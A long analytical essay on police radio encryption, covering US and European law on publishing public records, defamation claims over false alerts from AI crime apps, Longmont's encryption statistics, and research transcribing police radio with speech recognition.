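Stevens relied partly on the effort it would take to gather Medico's convictions from courthouses around the country. Many courts have since put their files online, and companies sell criminal background checks. A critic can argue that if the privacy interest came from the difficulty of searching, it should have shrunk as searching became easier. Stevens's remark that nobody would use FOIA for something freely available supports this view. Withholding the official record might then only make people rely on private compilations, which can be wrong. Official rap sheets can also be wrong, and the 1989 opinion acknowledged that they sometimes included information about other people with similar names.

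The argument for withholding also starts from Stevens's opinion. His concern that computers preserve what people would have forgotten has become stronger as storage and searching have become cheaper. Later courts have mostly agreed. The Supreme Court protected addresses that were already in telephone directories, and the Sixth Circuit began protecting mugshots because the internet had made them permanent. In her opinion in the phone case, Kagan similarly refused to let new technology reduce the privacy people had before it existed.

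But these rulings don't show that withholding a record protects anyone. That depends on whether the same compilation is available elsewhere. Withholding a conviction that appears on the first page of a web search gives little protection, but withholding an agency's list of every emergency call to a house could give a great deal if no one else has that list.

While a police channel is open, an app can build that list by recording the radio, so the agency's refusal to release it gives the household limited protection. Once the agency encrypts the channel, its own files may be the only complete history of new calls. Withholding them then protects the household much better, but it also leaves a reporter investigating slow responses without another complete source.

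## Can the law restrict republication instead of access?

American governments can rarely punish people for publishing accurate, lawfully obtained information. An agency that wants to keep its radio traffic off an app therefore usually has to stop the app's owner from hearing it. The law offers more help against false alerts, broken contracts and some uses of compiled records. European law also gives people rights over facts about them that are already public.

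### Names the press obtained lawfully

In 1972 a Georgia television station named a 17-year-old rape victim who had died. Its reporter had seen her name in indictments that a court clerk showed him. Georgia law made it a crime to publish a rape victim's name, and her father sued for invasion of privacy. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the station. Justice Byron White wrote that a state can't punish the accurate publication of information in court records open to the public, and that a state that wants to protect privacy should keep the information out of those records.

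In *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), two newspapers in Charleston, West Virginia, learned of a fatal shooting at a junior high school from a police radio frequency. Their reporters got the 14-year-old suspect's name by asking witnesses, police and a prosecutor, and the papers printed it without the court approval that state law required. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers. It held that if a newspaper lawfully obtains truthful information about a matter of public significance, officials may not punish its publication unless punishment is needed "to further a state interest of the highest order."

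The Court applied that test in *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989). A sheriff's department had left a report in its pressroom with the full name of a woman who said a stranger had robbed and sexually assaulted her. A trainee reporter copied the report, and the newspaper printed her name, against its own policy. A man then phoned the woman's mother and threatened to rape her daughter again, and the woman moved house. A jury ordered the newspaper to pay her $100,000 under a Florida law against publishing the names of sexual offense victims.

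The Supreme Court overturned the award. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that when government holds sensitive information, "a less drastic means than punishing truthful publication almost always exists" for protecting it. The department could have kept her name out of the pressroom. He also objected that the newspaper was liable however reasonably it had behaved, and that the law covered only the mass media, so a neighbour who maliciously spread her name would not have broken it.

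The Court had decided Charles Medico's case three months earlier. Under the two rulings, the FBI may refuse to release a compiled record, but if it releases one by mistake, the government will struggle to punish a newspaper that prints it. The rulings give police departments a reason to protect information before broadcasting it. They can do that by encrypting the radio or by training dispatchers to leave names off it, and Marshall's reasoning doesn't favour either method.

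Marshall declined to say that truthful publication is always protected, so the household with the overdose might argue that its address is of no public significance. That argument would probably fail, because he asked whether the article's general subject, violent crime, was important, not whether readers needed the woman's name. White, who had written the *Cox* opinion, dissented. He doubted that any private facts would remain protected if this woman could not recover damages.

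A state could also repeat Florida's mistake by banning only AI alert apps from publishing victims' addresses. A Facebook group run by people could still post them.

### Leaked calls and databases

The law may protect a publisher even when someone else obtained the material illegally. In 1993 someone illegally recorded a mobile phone call between two teachers' union officials in Pennsylvania, one of whom talked about blowing off school board members' front porches. Radio host Frederick Vopper got the tape from a third person and played it on air. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he was not liable, because he had played no part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue.

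Two of the six justices emphasised that someone on the call had threatened violence, so the protection may not extend to an illegally recorded call about somebody's overdose. It also would not protect a company that broke a police department's encryption itself. But a reporter who received decrypted audio of police misconduct from a stranger would have a strong defence.

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) extended constitutional protection to commercial data. Pharmacies sold records of which drugs each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used them to plan sales visits. Vermont barred selling or using these records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but let researchers and others have them. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that creating and sharing information is speech, and that Vermont had singled out marketers and their message.

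Lawyers disagree about how much *Sorrell* protects. The privacy group EPIC argues in its brief in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform LLC* (2025) that the ruling requires First Amendment scrutiny only for restrictions that discriminate by viewpoint. That reading is too narrow to fit Kennedy's language about information as speech, but his opinion leaves room for privacy laws. He suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances. A law that banned all sales of address-by-address emergency call histories might therefore be easier to defend than one that banned only sales to landlords.

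### New Jersey's Daniel's Law

The most important current test is the challenge to Daniel's Law, which protects the home addresses and unlisted telephone numbers of New Jersey's judges, prosecutors and police officers. A company has ten business days after receiving a removal request to stop disclosing this information, and owes at least $1,000 for each violation if it doesn't (Wildstein, 2026, *N.J. Supreme Court says Daniel’s Law imposes liability without proof of fault*).

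Many of the claims belong to Atlas Data Privacy, whose subscribers pay a fee, assign it their right to sue and share any damages. It has about 19,000 subscribers, according to a request published by New Jersey Courts in which a federal appeals court sought advice on the law. If one company ignored one request from each subscriber, it would owe at least $19 million. Police and correctional officers are also suing. They say that people who stalked or threatened at least two of them found the officers' addresses on data brokers' websites.

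In 2024 a federal judge, Harvey Bartle, upheld the law. He agreed that it restricted speech based on its content, but he applied the *Florida Star* test because the law protected privacy. He thought it would probably be unconstitutional to make companies pay when they had acted reasonably, for example if a natural disaster made them miss the deadline, so he interpreted the law as requiring negligence.

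The companies appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, which asked the New Jersey Supreme Court whether Bartle had interpreted the law correctly. On 12 August 2026, in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC*, the justices unanimously said he had not. The legislature had required wilful or reckless conduct for punitive damages but nothing similar for actual damages, and in 2022 it had deleted wording about what a reasonable person would believe. The justices left the Third Circuit to decide whether the law is constitutional.

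First Amendment experts thought this answer had probably doomed the law, according to Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say*. The state's attorney general disagreed with the ruling but promised to keep defending the law, as did Atlas. On 18 September the Third Circuit refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the lawsuits while it considered the challenge, Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal* reported. The litigation was ongoing in late October.

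By then another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, had struck down West Virginia's version. It found on 27 October 2026 that the law restricted speech because of its content and made data brokers liable in too many circumstances, according to *Court strikes down West Virginia law barring disclosure of public officials’ personal data* (Smalley, 2026). The law let officials sue a company without first asking it to remove anything. The trial judge, quoted by LexBlog, had written that the law "lacks any mechanism, such as a notice requirement or knowledge element," to limit its reach.

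New Jersey's law requires notice but lacks the knowledge element. The notice identifies the address and gives the company two weeks to act, so a company that keeps publishing has usually had a fair chance to stop. That is the best reason for the Third Circuit to uphold the law. The best reason to strike it down is that the Supreme Court also condemned automatic liability in *Florida Star*, and New Jersey's highest court has now confirmed that the state imposes it.

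News organisations supported the data brokers in West Virginia. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which lost the Medico case, led one of the briefs. A New Jersey dispute shows why journalists worry. Charles Kratovil, a local editor, found that New Brunswick's police director lived in Cape May, about two hours' drive away. He got the exact address lawfully through a public records request, but the director invoked Daniel's Law to stop him publishing it. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court upheld the restriction, reasoning that Kratovil could still report which town the man lived in. He could therefore publish most of his story, but another story might depend on the exact address.

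Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel’s Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a federal court also upheld the law as it applied to political fundraising companies, even though the court accepted that the law restricted political speech.

A similar right to have emergency calls removed would do little about AI alerts, because ten business days is two weeks, and CrimeRadar displays an entry for only that long anyway. The right would be more useful against a permanent archive, if residents knew it existed.

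### The alert about Jeremy Moen

Publishers have much less protection for false statements. On 28 May 2026 Jeremy Moen found his cousin's eight-year-old stepson in the water at a park in Park Rapids, Minnesota. He says he shouted "Don't make me put hands on you" to get the boy out. CrimeRadar then published an alert that labelled the resulting "officer assist" call a sex crime. Police filed no charges, according to Ground News' *Case involving Park Rapids man shows dangers of AI crime apps* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site Inforum.

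The Park Rapids Enterprise first reported the story on 15 June. According to Ground News' summary, the alert stayed online for two weeks, and Moen said he was afraid to walk his dog. He complained to the consumer protection division of the Minnesota attorney general's office and demanded that the company remove the alert within 72 hours. He was struggling to find a lawyer and was using the AI model Claude to prepare his case.

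Moen does not appear to have sued. The June reports describe a complaint and a demand, and Wu's *CrimeRadar Hit with Legal Threat Over False Sex Crime Label*, an automated digest, says only that Moen "plans legal action."

To win a defamation case, Moen would have to show that the company communicated a false statement about him that damaged his reputation, and that the company was at fault. If the alert didn't name him, he would also have to show that readers could tell it was about him. People who had seen him with the police, or who knew he walked his dog there, might have recognised him.

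The nearest precedent went against the plaintiff. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It falsely said that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Riehl soon established that this was wrong and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts, and lost in May 2025. The judge gave several independent reasons:

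- Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the statement as fact.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it.
- Walters had suffered no actual harm and wasn't entitled to other damages.

Moen's case looks stronger on each point. CrimeRadar sent its alert to the public as news of a local incident, whereas ChatGPT gave its answer to one sceptical editor. Moen also describes real effects on his life. The company had ample warning, since it had already apologised for false alerts in December 2025, the same month police in Marion County, Ohio, said the app "frequently provides false or misleading details", according to KBIA (2025). The company can reply that it has since improved its checks, warns users about errors, and promises only "potential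 incidents" in its App Store listing.

Evidence of general unreliability helps to prove negligence, which is normally all a private person must show to recover for actual harm. But if a court decides that the alert concerned a public issue, Moen could get presumed or punitive damages only by showing that the company knew this alert was false or seriously doubted it. When software publishes an alert that no employee has read, nobody at the company has doubted it, so automation could protect the company from the largest awards. The company loses that protection if it receives a complaint like Moen's, investigates and leaves the alert up.

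Another Minnesota case may offer more guidance. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google in March 2025 after an AI system falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. Wolf River says it lost customers who read this, a kind of financial loss that Walters lacked. Robby Starbuck, an activist, sued Meta over a chatbot's false claim that he had joined the attack on the US Capitol, but they settled four months later, so the case set no precedent. Bernie Rhodes, a media lawyer quoted in Lathrop GPM's *Minnesota Lawyer Features Bernie Rhodes on AI and Defamation Risk*, expects courts to apply ordinary libel standards to AI output.

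### Does platform immunity cover text that AI wrote?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service or its users as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This probably protects both Broadcastify, when it streams a volunteer's audio, and a neighbour who shares a CrimeRadar alert on Facebook. CrimeRadar itself has a weaker claim to immunity, because Section 230 doesn't cover information that a company is responsible for creating "in whole or in part."

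The company's best precedent is *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016). Colin O'Kroley searched for himself on Google and found a preview that placed the words "indecency with a child" next to his name. The words came from an unrelated case listed just before his. The Sixth Circuit held that Google was immune because its software had only extracted and displayed text that other people had written.

Google's preview contained words from the original document, but nobody on the radio in Park Rapids seems to have classified the call as a sex crime. If CrimeRadar's software added that label, the company created the part of the alert that Moen calls defamatory. That would weaken any argument that CrimeRadar only processes what dispatchers say. TownTalk Labs also says the app "uses AI to summarize and map potential incidents", which makes it harder to present the text as somebody else's.

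Whether immunity applies may depend on where an error arose. If a caller lies to 911 and the app reproduces the dispatcher's words exactly, immunity is a plausible defence. It is less plausible when the software transcribes the words incorrectly, and least plausible when a language model adds a detail that nobody said. Courts have not settled the question, and the *Walters* ruling did not depend on it.

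### When the alert is true

Defamation law can't help the overdose patient, since the report about him was accurate. Most states let people sue over the disclosure of private facts if the disclosure would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and the facts are not of legitimate public concern. A judge could easily decide that an address broadcast on an open channel is no longer private. Minnesota recognises this claim, but in 1998 its Supreme Court refused to recognise a related one, "false light", which covers misleading publicity. Moen therefore can't sue for false light instead of defamation.

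Contracts avoid much of the constitutional problem because the publisher has agreed to the restriction. Two Minnesota newspapers promised a political consultant anonymity and then named him. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment didn't stop him from seeking damages, even though the story was true. Broadcastify could similarly license its audio on condition that nobody builds an archive searchable by address. It has already used its position to get sensitive talkgroups removed from CrimeRadar. But a licence binds only the companies that sign it, so a competitor with its own receivers could ignore the condition, as ADS-B Exchange ignores the FAA's agreement about private jets.

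Other laws restrict how people use compiled information. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that assembles reports for landlords or employers must take reasonable steps to make them accurate and let people dispute errors. A landlord who rejects a tenant because of such a report must tell the tenant so. In 2012 Spokeo, a people-search company, paid $800,000 to settle federal charges that it had sold profiles to employers without following the Act. The Act would help the household if its landlord bought a screening report that included the three calls, but probably not if he looked them up himself on a free map.

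Consumer protection law covers what companies tell their customers. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, although it was 53 percent accurate in a test. A regulator could similarly challenge a company that exaggerated the accuracy of its alert app. Moen's complaint fits this law less well because he objects to what his neighbours were told about him through the app, not to what the company promised its users.

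### Public data in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, even if that information is already public. A company that compiles such information needs a legal basis, must keep the information accurate, and must often respond when people object or ask for their data to be deleted. Health information gets extra protection unless the person it describes "manifestly" made it public, so an overdose patient keeps that protection when a dispatcher reads out the call.

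Finland has restricted the bulk republication of tax records without restricting access to them. Anyone there can look up other people's taxable income. In 2002 two linked companies published the figures for 1.2 million people, and later offered a service that returned a person's income in reply to a text message. The Finnish authorities prohibited publication on that scale, but journalists could still report from the records. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the prohibition by 15 votes to 2, reasoning that a public interest in access to the records didn't create the same interest in publishing them in bulk without analysis. Under *Florida Star* and *Sorrell*, an American court would probably have struck the prohibition down.

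People can also limit how others find public facts. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Google to stop listing old newspaper notices about a Spanish man's debts in searches for his name. The newspaper kept the notices online, but that remedy restores some practical obscurity. The duty to keep personal data accurate may also give people a remedy for AI errors. In 2025 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, relied on that duty when he complained to his country's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely described him as the murderer of two of his sons. Unlike Walters, he did not have to bring a defamation suit.

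The GDPR requires each country to make exceptions for journalism where they are needed to protect free expression, and the right to deletion has a similar exception. Amateurs can qualify for the journalism exceptions. In 2019 the Court of Justice considered the case of a Latvian man who had filmed police officers taking his statement and posted the video on YouTube. It said the video could count as journalism if his only purpose was to inform the public, and left that decision to the Latvian courts. CrimeRadar could make the same argument for a live alert about a fire, but it would be less likely to succeed for a three-year history of calls to one house.

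The exceptions differ from country to country. Sweden has let companies with a publishing certificate run searchable databases of criminal cases under its constitutional protection for the press. Elsewhere, a regulator or judge may have to decide whether a website is journalism before it can stay online, and that power could also help officials suppress embarrassing reports. These rules are mostly untested on police radio in Europe because many police forces there encrypted their channels before the GDPR took effect in 2018.

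## What does the public lose when police radio is encrypted?

When police encrypt their radio, the public loses a source of information about events besides official police statements. People can often request a recording later, but only if they know something happened. The clearest example of open radio's value is from Baltimore, where reporters used archived radio traffic to contradict the police within days of a mass shooting. There is less evidence that open radio warns residents of danger in time, and some people have used it to commit crimes.

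### The Brooklyn Homes shooting

On the night of 1 July 2023, hundreds of people gathered for an annual block party at Brooklyn Homes, a public housing complex in Baltimore. At about 12:30 a.m. gunmen opened fire, killing two people and injuring 28. Richard Worley, the acting police commissioner, told reporters that officers arrived after the shooting and that police could have made a plan if they had known about the party in advance.

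The Baltimore Brew, a local news site, asked for the dispatch audio that week. Police said it was not available and gave no date for releasing it. The site instead reviewed five hours of the district's radio traffic from Broadcastify's archive (Reutter, 2023, *Police knew about guns, knives and injuries hours before mass shooting*). At 9:45 p.m. a dispatcher reported hundreds of armed people, and an officer joked about redirecting the call to the National Guard. At 10:22 the dispatcher passed on an anonymous report of people fighting and shooting, and an officer replied, "We're not going in the crowd."

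The Baltimore Banner also used radio traffic to question the police explanation. At the end of August, an official review confirmed the earlier reporting on what officers and their supervisors had known, according to *After-action report alleges officers’ indifference and party organizers’ resentment behind BPD inaction* (Shen, 2023). Worley said that "multiple officers" had already received disciplinary papers, according to Baltimore Brew's *After-action report answers some, but not all questions* (2023).

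Residents had been saying they called police for hours and got no help. The recordings supported them while the department was still giving a different account. No reporter had to be listening that night, because Broadcastify had kept a copy that the police didn't control. If the channel had been encrypted, volunteers could not have supplied that copy.

The same audio could have misled a live listener. After the 10:22 report, a police helicopter crew looked at the crowd and saw fireworks but nothing suspicious. A listener who immediately posted that there was a shooting at Brooklyn Homes might have been wrong, although there was one two hours later.

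### The Boulder chief's challenge

Boulder's police chief, Stephen Redfearn, doubts that scanner listeners do much to expose misconduct. After his department encrypted its radio in October 2025, he wrote in *A Message on Transparency, Safety, and Our Commitment to Boulder* that in 27 years he had never seen someone with a scanner app uncover a case of misconduct, but he had seen oversight systems catch problems. Boulder has an independent police monitor, an oversight panel and an internal standards unit, and it keeps recordings of every transmission.

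Redfearn may well be right about his own experience, since officers rarely describe their own misconduct over the radio and a scanner can't show how they treated someone during an arrest. But Baltimore is a counterexample to the broader suggestion that outside listeners don't matter. It also shows why a chief might not notice their contribution. When a reporter finds the recording and the department or city then investigates, the discipline that follows looks like the result of official oversight.

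Investigators in the Baltimore review might have reached the same findings without the press, since they could get the department's recordings. But the public would have had only Worley's version for almost two months.

Outside evidence matters more when people have good reason to distrust a department. Oakland's police have been under federal oversight since 2003, after more than 100 residents alleged that officers had beaten them and planted evidence. When the department planned to encrypt its radio in 2025, the chair of its civilian oversight commission called the plan "a bit of a surprise", according to Piedmont Exedra's *OPD delays rollout of police radio encryption amid technical issues, transparency concerns*. He stressed that the public could still request recordings. Requests help people who know what to ask for, but the department would hold the only complete copy.

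### When officials say little

Radio can also supply facts that officials have not yet released. On 21 April 2021, sheriff's deputies in Elizabeth City, North Carolina, killed Andrew Brown Jr. while serving drug-related warrants. The sheriff gave few details and no timetable for releasing body camera video. Two days later, Breed and Drew (2021) reported in *Calls mount for video release in fatal shooting by North Carolina deputies* that a responder in recordings from Broadcastify had described a 42-year-old man with a "gunshot to the back."

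The following Monday, Brown's family and their lawyers saw 20 seconds of video. WUNC (2021) reported that the lawyers said deputies had shot him in the back of the head. Their description differs from the one on the radio, but both suggest that he was facing away from the deputies. The radio description seems to have come from the ambulance response, so encrypting ambulance channels can also deprive the public of evidence about the police.

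A police radio recording can prove that someone gave an order without proving what happened next. In October 2025, federal agents and protesters clashed in Chicago's Brighton Park neighbourhood. Illinois Answers Project reported, based on radio traffic and a dispatcher's notes, that a lieutenant had told officers answering a federal agent's 911 call to wait a couple of blocks away, and then not to respond. According to Cities 92.9, police superintendent Larry Snelling said that officers had been there and that radio doesn't always reflect conditions on the ground. Both accounts could be true if some officers were already at the scene when the lieutenant gave the order.

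Police can also change what they say because they expect others to be listening. During another operation by federal agents in Chicago, a police captain phoned the city's emergency centre. He was worried about "whoever's listening on the radio" and wrongly claimed that the agents' unit was separate from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to South Side Weekly. In Longmont, Colorado, officers once suspected that a man they wanted to arrest in a supermarket had a scanner, so they announced over the radio that they would enter by the north door. When he moved, they came in from the south.

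### Warnings and their other listeners

Reporters traditionally used scanners to learn where to go. In the Kansas Press Association's *The distance between the police and public is literally widening* (2026), columnist Max McCoy recalls that newsrooms kept a scanner running and treated what they heard as a reason to ask questions. Reporters didn't publish the radio traffic, he writes, because stress and misunderstandings sometimes made it wrong. AI alert apps reverse that practice when they publish reports from the radio and correct errors afterward.

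Many ordinary households listened too. In 1982, police in Parsons, Kansas, estimated that 10 to 40 percent of the town's homes had scanners. McCoy used to switch his on when he saw police lights outside, and usually learned that an officer had stopped someone for driving the wrong way down his one-way street. The benefit was modest, but he could find out at once without calling a dispatcher.

It is harder to show that open radio has protected people in an emergency. The nearest evidence comes from the shooting at Annunciation Church in Minneapolis in August 2025, which killed two children and injured 21 others. Rick Abbott, who founded the MN Crime Watch page, told the Star Tribune that because of encryption, the scanner gave only "limited, fragmented details" that morning. He said his page had reported past shootings more fully and quickly. His account shows that information was lost, but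 not that anyone was hurt as a result.

People who hear about an emergency sometimes go to it. During an armed robbery at a Longmont petrol station, a family who had heard the call on their scanner at home came to the police perimeter to watch. In another Longmont case, the media arrived before the police at a house where someone had reportedly been shot.

Longmont Police Services describe more serious cases in a report on encryption. In 2013 a kidnapper's accomplice tracked officers on a scanner app so that the pair could abduct a child. Police found the child in Canada the next day. A robber told his victim that if the victim called the police, he would hear it on his scanner and come back and shoot. Some domestic abusers listened to find out where officers were before attacking, or where their victims had gone. These accounts come from the police, and many are brief.

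Callers face a similar danger. Researchers found that gangs in Chicago monitored scanners for information about people who had called the police, to retaliate against them, according to Route Fifty's *911 Dispatchers Frequently Release Personal Information of Callers, Report Says* (2019).

### What Longmont measured

Longmont's report is unusual because the police tried to measure what encryption achieved. According to Times-Call's *Longmont police scanners go silent for unannounced ‘pilot project’*, they began dispatching on an encrypted channel on 22 September 2018 without announcing it, and did not need the city council's approval. They compared the six months to 21 March 2019 with the same period a year earlier.

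| Measure | Open channel, 2017–18 | Encrypted channel, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Assaults on officers | 9 | 5 |
| Urgent calls that ended with "unable to locate" | 298 of 3,490 | 234 of 3,440 |
| Arrests and summonses on urgent calls | 492 | 500 |
| Arrests and summonses for burglary | 26 | 39 |
| Arrests and summonses for larceny, including shoplifting | 227 | 310 |
| Arrests and summonses for car theft | 39 | 20 |
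| Arrests and summonses for robbery | 9 | 7 |
| All arrests and summonses | 3,066 | 2,958 |

The second row shows the strongest result in the police's favour. The share of urgent calls ending in "unable to locate", which often means that officers couldn't find the suspect, fell from 8.5 to 6.8 percent. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

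But "unable to locate" results fell by 64, while arrests and summonses rose by only eight. If officers were catching people who used to escape, arrests should have risen more. Officers may have found people they had no reason to arrest, or recorded outcomes differently.

The 44 percent fall in assaults on officers was a drop from only nine to five. If 14 assaults were divided at random between two equal periods, a split at least that uneven would occur about 42 percent of the time.

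The figures in the report's main pages also favour encryption. They show that arrests for car thefts in progress doubled, from one to two. Only the appendix shows that arrests for all car thefts fell by almost half, although calls about car theft rose by 13 percent.

The department surveyed 163 officers, and 123 replied. All but two said they felt safer, and all but one supported encryption. Their average safety rating was 3.55 for the period before the change and 8.72 for the period after. However, they seem to have given both ratings after the switch, which followed what police considered a credible plot to ambush them. Memories of that threat could have lowered the first rating.

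To measure privacy, the department counted calls of types likely to involve sensitive information, such as domestic violence, child abuse and suicide attempts. It treated all 1,721 calls in the first period as exposures and all 1,749 in the second as exposures prevented. These figures show how many people encryption might protect, but not how often anyone had broadcast a name or a medical condition.

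In May 2019, the city's public safety department told the council that encryption had helped officers catch criminals more efficiently, according to Times-Call's *Experts*. But it acknowledged that social and economic changes could also affect crime figures. A comparison with a similar town that kept its radio open over the same months would have helped separate those changes from the effect of encryption.

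None of the measures covered what residents lost. Police could have counted the incidents the local press reported, or measured how long those reports took to appear. Even that would have understated the loss from full encryption, because officers' survey comments show that the *Times-Call* newspaper still had a police radio.

### What AI can find in the recordings

*Race and Privacy in Broadcast Police Communications* (Venkit, Graziul and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1997 study that matched radio transmissions to police records. The study found that the transmissions were a valid way to observe what officers did, but that the work took too much labour. Speech recognition has since removed much of that labour, which lets apps publish every call and researchers look for patterns across them.

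*Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (Trujillo, Perhala and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 14 million transmissions collected from 34 American cities between July 2025 and July 2026. The researchers recorded 67 Broadcastify streams, used software to separate speech from silence, and transcribed the speech with a version of Whisper. The collection runs to about 100,000 hours, which would take one person 48 years to hear at 40 hours a week.

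Their most useful finding for accountability concerns ShotSpotter, a system of microphones designed to detect gunfire. Many departments don't disclose that they use it. The researchers searched the transcripts for its name and, despite some false matches, could distinguish three cities with active contracts (Detroit, San Francisco and Philadelphia) from three without (Chicago, Los Angeles and Saint Paul). A reporter could use the same method to check whether a department had really stopped using a controversial technology.

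Other searches worked less well. In Chicago, mentions of immigration and deportation peaked during each major protest against ICE, but many other peaks matched no protest. Trujillo and colleagues describe their analyses as illustrations rather than robust results.

The collection's size is also a little misleading. In Bend, Salem and Redmond, Oregon, and in Peoria, Illinois, the average clip lasted more than a day, probably because background noise stopped the software from detecting the gaps between transmissions. These four cities account for about 7,500 of the 100,000 hours, and much of that time may contain no speech.

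Response times are an obvious subject for this research but are difficult to measure. Volunteers' feeds can run up to a minute late, and official ones fifteen minutes or more, so Trujillo and colleagues warn against using their data to establish exactly when police acted. A steady delay wouldn't affect the interval between a dispatch and an arrival, because both would appear equally late. Detecting the arrival is a larger problem. Baltimore officers announce it with the code "10-23", and Molloy and colleagues found that Whisper often misses the "10". A study using uncorrected transcripts could therefore miss many arrivals.

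People can still produce better evidence on a small scale. Venkit and colleagues used human transcripts of eight hours of radio from each of three Chicago dispatch zones on one Friday in August 2018. Officers and dispatchers mentioned Black men much more often than other groups. Even in the majority-white zone, about eight times as many transmissions mentioned a Black man (1.22 percent) as a white man (0.15 percent).

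This doesn't show that officers chose to focus on Black men, because dispatchers often repeat descriptions from callers. A single day in one city is also a small sample. But the study shows whom police were looking for before they stopped anyone, which arrest records don't show.

The same transcripts show that open radio can also compromise privacy. About one in five transmissions (1,817 of 9,115) contained information that could help identify someone, most often a location or a name. The share was similar in all three zones, though slightly higher in the majority-white one. The researchers nevertheless conclude that Black residents face a greater privacy risk because police talk about them more. Keeping the channel open helps reveal that disparity, but it also makes personal information about the people affected available to anyone listening.

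Trujillo and colleagues dealt with this conflict by keeping their transcripts private. They consider it ethical to study the recordings but unethical to publish text that would make abuse easier. They are exploring ways for other academics to extract totals without seeing individual calls. Keeping the transcripts private doesn't protect people from a company that makes its own. Encryption would stop that company, but it would usually stop the researchers too. They lost some streams when departments encrypted their radio during the study.

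### Who bears each loss?

Few residents listen to police radio themselves, so encryption affects most of them through the reporters and local alert pages that do. The loss is hard to notice because people don't know which stories went unreported. When Sedgwick County announced that it would encrypt, it told journalists they could still contact its emergency centre with urgent questions, but a reporter has to know about an incident before asking about it.

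Small newsrooms probably lose more than large ones. A scanner let a newsroom with one reporter on duty decide which event was worth attending. Requesting records later can be expensive. *BPD’s Move to Encrypted Radio Raises Transparency Concerns*, published by Yellow Scene Magazine, says the magazine sued Boulder after the city tried to charge thousands of dollars for body camera footage. The magazine has an interest in the dispute, but its experience shows why a small publication may not benefit much from a promise of access on request.

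Officers benefit most directly from encryption because suspects can no longer follow them on the radio. But an independent recording can also protect junior officers by showing who made a decision. After the Brooklyn Homes shooting, someone on the radio asked for help from the neighbouring county's police. Another speaker refused, saying, "I make that decision."

Whether encryption helps or harms victims and people named in calls depends on what happens after the call. A woman hiding from a violent partner is safer if he can't hear where she is, but if police ignore her call, a recording outside their control may be her best evidence. AI strengthens both her interest in privacy and her interest in an independent record, because software can find her address in an archive as easily as it can find a pattern of ignored calls.

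The recordings from Brooklyn Homes supported residents who said that police had not come when they called. But they also included a dispatcher's report that a caller had said someone shot his sister, along with the exact address.

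## Which arrangements keep some access open?

An agency can encrypt only its sensitive channels, keep personal details off the air, release audio after a delay, lend radios to reporters, or publish a list of calls instead of the audio. Any arrangement open to the whole public is also open to AI companies. Under the arrangements that keep those companies out, an agency or another official body chooses who can listen, which usually excludes people who run local alert pages too.

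| Arrangement | Who gets access | Main cost | What an AI company could compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open dispatch, encrypted sensitive channels (Seattle) | Anyone, live | Officers must change channels | Every dispatched call, with its location |
| Personal details kept off open channels (Woodland, California, 2020) | Anyone, live | Training and slower exchanges | The same, with fewer names |
| Delayed stream (Chicago) | Anyone, about half an hour late | Removing restricted information | A full archive, but only late alerts |
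| Radios for approved media (Boulder) | Three news outlets, live | About $6,000 a radio | Nothing, unless an outlet shared the audio |
| Delayed platform for the press (New York, proposed) | Press-card holders, an hour late | Running the platform and checking applicants | Little, if journalists keep to the terms |
| Dashboard (Tucson) | Anyone, up to half an hour late | Losing what officers said | Call types, times and general locations |

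### Keeping some details off the air

Seattle has changed public access least. According to the Seattle Police Department's *Seattle Police to enhance encryption to radios in early 2026*, the department planned to encrypt information about a person's identity, the names of victims and witnesses, building access data such as door codes, and tactical radio traffic. Listeners would still be able to hear on its dispatch channels when and where incidents were happening. Anyone can request the encrypted recordings.

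Under this arrangement, a stranger who hears about an overdose learns the address but probably not the patient's name. An AI company can still build a history of calls to that address.

Woodland's 2020 policy has much the same effect. It listed combinations of details that officers should not broadcast openly, which doesn't require a second channel if officers can share those details by phone or on the computer in the car.

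The Tucson Police Department rejected split channels because switching between them can slow communication, cause confusion and make emergencies more dangerous. Seattle's police warn that officers who suspect someone is listening may stop using the radio altogether, which makes it harder to coordinate. Neither department gives figures, though Seattle could supply some by counting how often officers read out a victim's name on an open channel.

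### Releasing information late

Chicago encrypts its police channels and streams the traffic after a delay, which was planned to be 30 minutes, according to The New York Sun's *As the New York Police Department Encrypts its Radio Transmissions*.

Delaying the release of police radio audio protects police operations much better than it protects privacy. A half-hour delay would probably have stopped the man in Minneapolis who followed a manhunt on a scanner and arrived before the police. It would not have hindered the Baltimore reporters who went through archived radio traffic days after the Brooklyn Homes shooting. But it does little for a woman hiding from a violent partner, because she will probably still be at the same address when the audio is released.

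A half-hour delay also affects AI companies' products unevenly. It makes an alert about a gunman much less useful but leaves an archive of every call just as complete. Researchers transcribed police radio from 34 cities, including Chicago.

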